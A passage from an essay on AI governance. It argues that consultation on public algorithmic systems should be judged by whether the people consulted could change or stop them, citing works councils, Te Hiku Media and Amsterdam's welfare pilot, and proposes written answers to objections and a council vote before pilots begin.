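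Consultation should be judged by whether the people consulted could have changed the system or stopped it. A German works council can do both, within limits, and Te Hiku Media could do both with its own recordings. Amsterdam's Participation Council could change the design. An Article 27 assessment need not give anyone either power.

If a panel of affected people opposes a public system, the city could be required to answer its objections in writing and put the question to a vote of the elected council before any pilot begins. This rule would have made a difference in Amsterdam. Giving every panel a veto would go too far, since a small group can be unrepresentative and a welfare office also has duties to taxpayers and future claimants. Even the weaker rule would work only for people whom somebody can find and invite. A bank could ask a consumer organisation to speak for future applicants,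 but nobody knows who will appear in a fake picture next year, including the company whose software will make it.
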